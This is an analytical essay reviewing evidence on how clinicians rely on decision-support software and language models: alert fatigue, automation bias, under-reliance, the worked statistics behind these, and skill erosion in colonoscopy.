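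The fourth premise would still need support. Doctors might override a true alert because its wording was unclear, they disagreed with it, or they underestimated the risk. Murad and colleagues provide some evidence that exposure to alerts reduces responses, but they didn't measure whether the responses were appropriate.

It is also uncertain how much patients lose when doctors override interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts influenced prescribing (odds ratio 2.08) but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit, and doctors' overrides may partly explain the weak result, so it can't show that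 following every alert would be useless.

An experiment could distinguish fatigue from correct dismissal. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see many or few low-value alerts for several months, and show both groups the same high-value ones. Experts who didn't know how the clinician had responded, or what happened to the patient, would decide which alerts were true. If clinicians with the heavier load overrode more of the true alerts, that would be evidence of alert fatigue. If both groups overrode few true alerts, most dismissals would be correct. If both overrode many, the cause would more likely be something else, such as unclear wording, unless even the lighter load caused fatigue.

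Such a study would have to be large because true alerts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in overrides of true alerts, researchers would need about 350 true alerts in each group. If one alert in 12 is true, the experts would have to review about 8,500 alerts in total, compared with 382 in Seoul. They would need to review even more because alerts to the same doctor tend to get similar responses. The software can count overrides automatically, which probably explains why studies report them so much more often.

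Even a clear rise in missed true alerts wouldn't show that the doctors were reasoning badly, because a doctor who can't tell serious alerts from trivial ones has good reason to read less as the trivial ones multiply. The researchers could test for this by adding a reliable mark to the true alerts at the end of the experiment and telling the doctors what it means. Doctors who had been saving their attention should start responding to the marked alerts almost at once. If they kept closing the marked alerts, habit would be a better explanation.

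## Automation bias: giving software advice too much weight

Clinicians override most alerts, but software advice also leads them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A doctor shows automation bias when she gives the software's advice more weight than its reliability warrants. Following wrong advice isn't enough to show this bias, because even very reliable software is sometimes wrong. We first need to know how much weight the advice deserved.

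Suppose a doctor and a program each choose between the same two diagnoses. The doctor is right with probability *d* and the program with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

*a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*d*]

If the doctor is right 70% of the time and the program 90%, the program is right in 79% of their disagreements. A doctor who knows nothing else should follow it every time, although she will be wrong in the other 21%. If the program is right only half the time, it is right in 30% of the disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

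Real doctors also have other information, such as how sure they are and whether the program's reasons fit the patient. A doctor shows automation bias if she regularly follows the program when everything she knows, including its track record, supports her own answer.

### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

A commission error is acting on wrong software advice, such as withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as overlooking a tumour that an AI did not mark. These terms describe what went wrong but not why, and someone who relied on the software sensibly can make either error.

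One possible cause is complacency, or checking too little. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, defines automation complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. A radiologist is complacent if she barely glances at the parts of a scan that the AI left unmarked when the risk justified a longer look. If she sees a suspicious shadow there and dismisses it only because the AI didn't mark it, she has checked enough but given the AI too much weight.

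In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the first failure weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Calling the first one complacency makes the practical difference easier to see. More time might help a radiologist who isn't looking, but not one who looks and then defers to the software.

Doctors can also make errors because they were given false information, whether by software or by another source. A doctor who relies on a mislabelled blood sample has not reasoned badly if she had no cause to doubt the label. Experiments on automation bias have to distinguish these errors from those caused by trusting software too much, but most have not done so.

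### Prescribing experiments

In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 simulated patients each. The doctors chose a drug, saw the software's advice and could then change their minds. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%.

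The 5.2%, or about 27 cases, makes the danger look small because it is a share of all 520 cases, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in 156 cases. If the doctors' first answers were right in about half of those, or roughly 79, then wrong advice overturned about a third of these correct answers.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training. Each student worked through nine prescribing scenarios, each with one dangerous order. Three had no decision support. In three others, an alert correctly flagged the dangerous order. In the remaining three, the software missed the dangerous order and raised a false alert about a safe drug.

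| | No software | Correct software | Wrong software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In the scenarios without software, the students missed almost half of the dangerous orders, so the software's errors account for about 29 of the 78 percentage points. These errors account for 57 of the 64 points in the second row.

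By a rough estimate from the same data, software would have to be wrong in more than 40% of scenarios before the students were better off without it. Counting every kind of prescribing error, they made 320 errors without software, 132 with correct software and 597 with wrong software, so correct software prevented 188 errors and wrong software added 277. The estimate assumes that students always rely on the software to the same degree and that all errors are equally serious. Real orders are also dangerous far less often than those in the scenarios.

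The students had some reason to trust the alerts. Lyell and colleagues had told them the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, when in fact they were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. But the students also had a drug reference on the same screen, and were told to double-check alerts against it and to believe it if the two disagreed. Following a false alert 64% of the time is hard to defend under those conditions. The result may apply less to real wards, where a mistake can hurt someone.

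Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and more complex cases to make automation bias worse, but neither had a significant effect. The test of complexity was weak, because the complex cases, though longer, were barely harder for students working without software.

### Wrong advice about images

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

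When the software's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

These figures don't measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI. If inexperienced readers would have rated 50% correctly on their own, half of the gap between their accuracy with correct suggestions and with wrong ones would come from the correct suggestions helping them. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. The difference between inexperienced and experienced readers isn't clear evidence of bias, since less accurate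 readers should defer more often.

Other experiments have included an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were alone. The review also reports that correct advice multiplied the probability of a right decision by ten. This must refer to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 50% chance of a right decision to 91%.

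Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), these recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested readers with a commercial AI's real mistakes instead of planted ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed mammograms from 60 cases without AI, then with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The median reader's sensitivity for these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

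The AI's false alarms did not lead readers to recall more healthy women. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's scan, readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). This could mean that readers are better at resisting false alarms than at noticing cancers the AI missed. But readers would also find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't rule out such a change between rounds. If readers also found fewer of the cancers that the AI did mark, general reluctance would be the better explanation.

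Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes are tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity. Perhaps readers looked at many of the tumours and dismissed them, which would mean they gave the AI's advice too much weight rather than becoming complacent. However, an average over a whole case could hide a large change at the tumour itself. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract of the same study, attributes the shorter fixations to the false alarms rather than the missed cancers.

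### What language models changed

The software in the earlier experiments produced an alert, a drug name, a rating or a mark on an image. A language model can write several paragraphs of reasoning, cite sources and answer follow-up questions. A common worry is that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

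The advice has also become much more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 92.7% of 2,207 dermatology questions correctly. Physicians working alone scored 70.8% on a sample of these questions. More accurate advice deserves more weight, so doctors who follow it more often than the students followed their alerts in 2017 may be less biased than the students were. But they also get less practice at catching its errors.

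### The trial in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues examined whether teaching doctors about AI protects them from its mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

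The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

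Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

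The averages understate the effect of a misleading recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given misleading advice named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the misleading cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), 29 percentage points less often than the other group. The same calculation gives a reasoning score of about 62%, 23 points below the other group's.

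Because the trial had no group without AI, this gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help that the other group got from right advice. In the American trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The cases and scoring were different, but if the Pakistani physicians would also have scored 75% alone, 13 of the 23 points would be harm and 10 would be help. If they would have scored 62% alone, the wrong advice did no harm on average, but that seems unlikely because wrong advice from software clearly did harm in the experiments that had an unaided baseline.

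Wrong advice still influenced doctors in the trial after a 20-hour course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planting errors in the software's advice gives researchers enough mistakes to study, but it also makes the software far less reliable than it normally is. Chanda and colleagues avoided this by using errors an AI made on its own. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered, saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

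The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17, or about a third, which is close to the estimate for the general practitioners in Goddard's study.

Some of these physicians might have changed their minds without any advice. In the published counts, physicians switched to a wrong answer in only six of the 473 decisions (1.3%) where they and the AI were both right at first. Spontaneous changes of mind alone therefore explain few of the 17 losses, though physicians were probably less sure on questions the AI got wrong.

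Chanda and colleagues argue that this doesn't look like automation bias, which they define as adopting nearly all advice and almost never resisting it when it is wrong. That standard is too lenient, because a doctor can give advice too much weight without following all of it. But the numbers still support their conclusion. In the 219 decisions where only the doctor or the AI was right at first, the AI was right 171 times (78%). If the doctors had copied every AI answer, they would have scored 87.5% instead of 82.6%. Overall, they didn't give the AI too much weight, even though they lost 17 correct answers by following it.

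The physicians' main safeguard against the AI's errors was their own judgment of whether the sources supported its answer. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, she abandoned her answer in 15 of 23 decisions if she thought a source supported the AI, and in two of 25 if she thought none did. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk, since a source can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. It is a risk, but a source that seemed supportive was also evidence that the AI was right. When only one of them was right, it was the AI 84% of the time if the physician found a supportive source and 67% if she didn't. There were few harmful cases, and the quality of the sources was not randomized.

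Rosbach and colleagues report a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%, in their study of tumour-cell estimates. Like Goddard's 5.2%, this is a share of all cases. In 38 of 560 estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, the AI led to a correction. Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones even though the experts' estimates improved on average, presumably because many estimates moved closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right. Some switches may reflect ordinary variation in a pathologist's estimates from one round to the next.

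Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, and consider it consistent with automation bias.

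The ratings don't quite show that, because the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them. Those who changed their rankings were probably correct to say that it had, but they could know this without knowing whether the change was right. The study also had no group that reconsidered the case without the AI. Students with the lowest first scores improved most, but people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

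Evidence from live care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could miss automation bias, which causes harm in the few cases where the software is wrong. Copying the chatbot in those cases would barely change the average note.

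### From lower scores to automation bias

Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations lowered performance "by inducing automation bias". The inference takes several steps:

1. Physicians who received planted errors did worse than physicians who received error-free advice.
2. The groups were random, so the errors caused the difference.
3. The errors lowered scores because physicians followed them.
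4. Following them meant giving the advice more weight than its reliability warranted.
5. Physicians gave it that weight because it came from software.
6. So the trial shows automation bias.

There is good evidence that the planted errors caused the difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians, but the confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. Physicians probably did follow the errors to some extent, though some of the difference may be due to the lack of correct advice.

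It is much harder to show that the physicians gave the advice too much weight. For one group, the trial made the software wrong in half of the cases, and nothing suggests that the physicians knew this. Suppose GPT-4o is normally right in nine out of ten such cases and a physician is right in seven. By the formula above, GPT-4o would be right in 79% of their disagreements in ordinary use, so following it would be the right policy. In that group, the same policy would fail in 70% of disagreements. A physician could therefore have given GPT-4o's advice the right weight for ordinary use and still have done badly in the trial.

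Jovchevski and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that people who defer to a system may lack confidence in their own judgment. They argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's capabilities warrant, however confident the user feels. They are right that a user's self-doubt doesn't make software reliable. But whether to follow the software also depends on how often the user is right, and confidence is often a rough guide to that. They also propose judging trust by whether decisions turned out correct, which risks hindsight bias.

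Their best example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an unusual income is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring software learned from data with few such applicants, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. A medical equivalent would be a dermatologist who knows that a program learned mostly from images of pale skin and still follows it over her own judgment on dark skin. She would be biased even if the program happened to be right, because she ignores a specific reason to doubt it.

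The physicians in Pakistan may also have had specific reasons to doubt the advice. The planted errors were clinically significant, and the physicians had reference sources, training in critical evaluation and an average of 12.5 minutes per case. If most physicians would have found the right diagnosis on their own, the facts of the case supported a different diagnosis from the one advised, and those who followed the advice probably either checked too little or discounted what they found. A comparison group working without the advice would have helped to show whether most physicians could find the right diagnosis on their own.

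### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that physicians went wrong because the advice came from software. They argue that wrong information from a colleague would have had the same effect. The trial can't rule this out because nobody received the same errors from a human source, so it may have measured only how physicians respond to false information.

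The evidence on whether the source of advice matters is mixed. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues described earlier, wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist, which supports the objection.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two studies from outside medicine with the opposite result. In one, Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots in a flight simulator an automated checklist that listed the wrong engine to shut down during a fire, and 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% using a traditional checklist. But unless the traditional checklist also listed the wrong engine, the study compared wrong advice with no advice.

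Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from an expert. Participants in a game saw another player's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so after the AI-labelled advice. The expert-labelled advice had no significant effect. People can therefore defer to software more than to a human, but these participants were not clinicians and had no patient to examine.

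If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, doctors need to get better at checking advice from anyone, and a course that teaches them to be wary of machines would address the wrong problem. Hospitals still need to protect patients from wrong software advice, and one faulty program can mislead far more doctors than one mistaken colleague can.

Qazi and colleagues don't appear to have answered the objection directly, and their next trial doesn't settle it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. In both groups, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average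 of three other language models.

The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues now describe the aim as calibrating trust, or matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, which is a better standard than counting how often doctors make mistakes. But a traffic light that reflects a second opinion on the case gives physicians new evidence, so it would help even those who had already trusted ChatGPT the right amount. A similar warning might help just as much against a colleague's mistakes.

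### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could give physicians the same cases with no advice, with wrong advice from a colleague, or with the same wrong advice from software. The table shows how often physicians might find the correct diagnosis under three explanations. The figures are invented, except for 62%, which is the Pakistani trial's estimate for misleading cases.

| Explanation | No advice | Colleague's wrong advice | Software's wrong advice |
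|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice does no harm, and the trial's gap was missing help | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| Wrong advice misleads doctors more when it comes from software | 75% | 70% | 62% |

The last pattern would confirm that the source matters. To rule out a justified preference for the software, the researchers should choose cases in which both sources are right equally often, say 80% of the time, and tell the physicians this rate. Physicians who still followed the software more than the colleague would be treating equal evidence unequally. To learn whether they gave the software too much weight or the colleague too little, the researchers would have to compare the weight physicians gave each source with the weight that an 80% success rate warrants.

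The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If physicians followed a colleague's wrong advice 30% of the time and the software's 40% of the time, each group would need about 350 misleading cases, as in the alert experiment proposed earlier. If each physician saw three of these cases, each group would need about 140 physicians, with some allowance for clustering, compared with 22 in Pakistan. One experiment might not be enough, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

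The same experiment could separate complacency from giving the advice too much weight. Each misleading case would include a test result that contradicts the advice, and physicians would have to click to open it. Physicians who followed the advice without opening the result would have checked too little. Those who opened it and still followed the advice may have given the advice too much weight or failed to take in what they read. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still made the error. Asking physicians afterwards what the test had shown would help distinguish those who gave the advice too much weight from those who hadn't taken in the result.

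## Under-reliance and the meaning of appropriate reliance

Under-reliance is the opposite of automation bias: a clinician gives software advice less weight than its reliability warrants, and so rejects correct advice she had good reason to follow. The same doctors can make both errors. In the dermatology trial of GPT-5 by Chanda and colleagues, physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They lost 17 correct answers by following wrong advice, but ended up with a wrong answer in at least 61 of the 171 decisions where only the AI was right at first.

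Appropriate reliance means following software advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. No doctor can do this every time, because she doesn't know whether the advice is right when she has to decide. We can only judge whether her way of using the advice gives the best results she could expect from what she knows, so rejecting a correct answer doesn't prove under-reliance.

### Two reasons for rejecting good advice

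Some clinicians may dislike taking advice from software, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. Experienced doctors found no more growths with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest aversion as one explanation, and some of the doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing. But the doctors may also have already been finding nearly all the growths without the AI.

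Other clinicians are willing to use the advice but combine it badly with their own evidence. Suppose a radiologist has studied a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. An AI then reports pneumonia, and it makes that report nine times as often for patients who have pneumonia as for those who don't. How far she should move depends on how much of the AI's evidence she has already taken into account:

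| Share of the AI's evidence that is new to her | Correct probability | If she treats all of it as new | If she also gives it only half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Half | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| None | 50% | 90% | 75% |

Half the evidence here means a likelihood ratio of 3, since two such pieces multiply to 9. The radiologist in the last column makes two mistakes, which happen to cancel out in the middle row. She relies on the AI too little in the top row and too much in the bottom row. Telling her to trust the AI more would help with the first kind of case and hurt with the second.

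Researchers could tell the two problems apart by attributing the same advice to a colleague, as in the tests for automation bias. A doctor who dislikes algorithms should then give the advice more weight, while a doctor who combines evidence badly should make the same mistake with either source.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists made both mistakes in that example. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same image.

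Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should give cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings, which he calls "automation neglect". He and the physician Eric Topol now advocate separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

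*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data on 227 radiologists and 324 patients from the experiment, using the judgment of five expert radiologists as the standard. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, but less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation.

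This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows how often she is right can better judge when to defer. But the evidence is tentative, because the link between confidence and benefit was no longer statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that used a different measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

### Doctors who score below their software

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence of under-reliance. In this trial, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as conventional references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

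Many of the physicians may never have received excellent advice from GPT-4, so we can't conclude that they ignored it. Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 each full case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds, while the physicians had to write their own questions. A doctor who asks a narrow question and gets a narrow answer isn't giving good advice too little weight. The researchers suggest that training in prompting might help. Responses also earned points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so some of GPT-4's lead may reflect thorough writing.

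Physicians gained far more in a later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All 58 physicians who completed it had taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional references (adjusted difference 27.5 points, 95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians with access to it.

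These physicians captured about 70% of the model's advantage (27.5 of 39 points), compared with about an eighth in the American trial (2 of 16). The course may explain the difference, but the Pakistani trial had no untrained group for comparison. Its physicians also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve. *Augmentation or erosion?* concluded from the American trial alone that AI assistance had not improved open-ended diagnosis, and the Pakistani result weakens that conclusion.

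Software has since become more accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard published cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

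The first comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because hospitals would usually send such hard cases to specialists. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients and that a hospital study is planned. The comparison was also between physicians and software, so it doesn't show how well the two would do together.

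### When the same scrutiny starts to do harm

A clinician who reviews the software's answers can improve them or make them worse. Suppose she corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases:

| | Software right in 850 cases | Software right in 950 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she keeps | 765 | 855 |
| Errors she corrects | 90 | 30 |
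| Cases the pair gets right | 855 | 885 |
| Effect of her review | 5 more right | 65 fewer right |

She is equally careful in both columns, but the better software makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more correct answers for her to spoil. In general, if the software is right with probability *a*, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors and overrides a share *o* of its correct answers, the pair is right with probability

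*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Her review helps only if *a* is less than *c* / (*c* + *o*), which is about 86% in this example. If the software is right 95% of the time, she would have to cut her wrongful overrides from 10% to about 3% just to avoid lowering overall accuracy.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the 30 errors she corrects could each have killed a patient and the 95 she introduces each cause only an unnecessary blood test, her review is well worth having. The calculation also assumes that she doesn't change her habits as the software improves.

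Clinicians do seem to change how much they rely on software as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have become complacent, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some of these radiologists were probably relying on the AI too much or too little.

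Agreement with the software is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. In the worked example, the clinician accepts 82.5% of the software's answers when her review helps and 87.5% when it harms. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) separates how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner et al. (2026) found that agreement reached 81% but the appropriateness of reliance varied.

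### Four zones of reliance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who objected to the conclusions of the trial with planted errors, propose a framework for deciding when to rely on software. It depends on whether the clinician or the software is more accurate, and on whether their errors overlap. Crossing the two gives four zones, with roughly these implications:

| | Errors mostly overlap | Errors mostly differ |
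|---|---|---|
| Software more accurate | Follow the software. The clinician's review adds little. | Follow the software unless there is a specific reason not to. A good review could add a lot. |
| Clinician more accurate | Keep the clinician's answer. The software adds little. | Keep the clinician's answer unless the software points to something she missed. It could add a lot. |

The emergency cases in Microsoft's test show how the two factors work. The software was right in 80 cases out of 100 and the physicians in 47, but these totals are compatible with very different amounts of overlap:

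| Cases out of 100 | As much overlap as possible | Independent errors | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 47 | 38 | 27 |
| Only the software right | 33 | 42 | 53 |
| Only the physician right | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Neither right | 20 | 11 | 0 |

The cases in which only the software is right outnumber those in which only the physician is right by 33, because the cases both get right count equally towards each total. This difference is the same however much their errors overlap, so a doctor who knows nothing else should still follow the earlier rule and side with the more accurate software when the two disagree.

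The overlap between her errors and the software's determines how much more she could achieve if she could tell who was right. If she judged every disagreement correctly, she would add nothing to the software's 80 correct answers in the first column, nine in the second and 20 in the third. Researchers can't tell from accuracy rates alone which column is closest to the truth, so they have to compare the errors case by case. Overlap can also depend on how people use the software. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 often repeated physicians' diagnoses when it saw them before giving its own, which probably made their errors more alike.

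### When nobody knows the accuracy for this patient

The zones are based on averages, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose the software is right for 95% of ordinary patients but only 60% of those with a transplanted organ, and the doctor is right for 75% of both. If one patient in ten has a transplant, the software's average accuracy is 91.5%. Under the framework, she should follow it unless she has a specific reason not to. But if she used her own judgment for the transplant patients and followed the software for the rest, overall accuracy would rise to 93%.

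She can only do this if she knows or suspects that the software does worse with transplant patients. If she is right, trusting her own judgment raises the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points (from 60% to 75%). If she is wrong and the software works as well as usual, it lowers the chance by 20 points (from 95% to 75%). Overriding the software therefore makes a correct answer more likely only if she is at least 57% sure that it does worse with these patients. Knowing that its developers tested it on very few transplant patients might justify that much confidence, but a feeling that the patient is unusual would not, because every patient is unusual in some way.

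Hospitals can sometimes measure for which patients a doctor's judgment adds something to an algorithm's prediction. The doctor otherwise has to guess this. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding these groups of patients. In one test on 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms were competitive with expert radiologists overall, but the radiologists could still have had something to add on some groups of X-rays.

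The method needs many similar patients whose correct diagnosis is known. For a patient with a rare combination of diseases, the framework correctly identifies what the doctor would need to know but can't supply it. She has to fall back on the average and on any specific reasons for doubt. Sometimes she can order another test instead of choosing between the two answers. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of reliance alone miss some of the ways AI is useful to clinicians, and prompting a worthwhile test is plausibly one of them.

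### Does regular use of AI erode skill?

The examples so far have assumed that doctors' own ability stays the same. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs that it declines after they use AI. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI for finding growths in the bowel. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

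| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

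The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests heavier workloads could have tired the doctors or left them less time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

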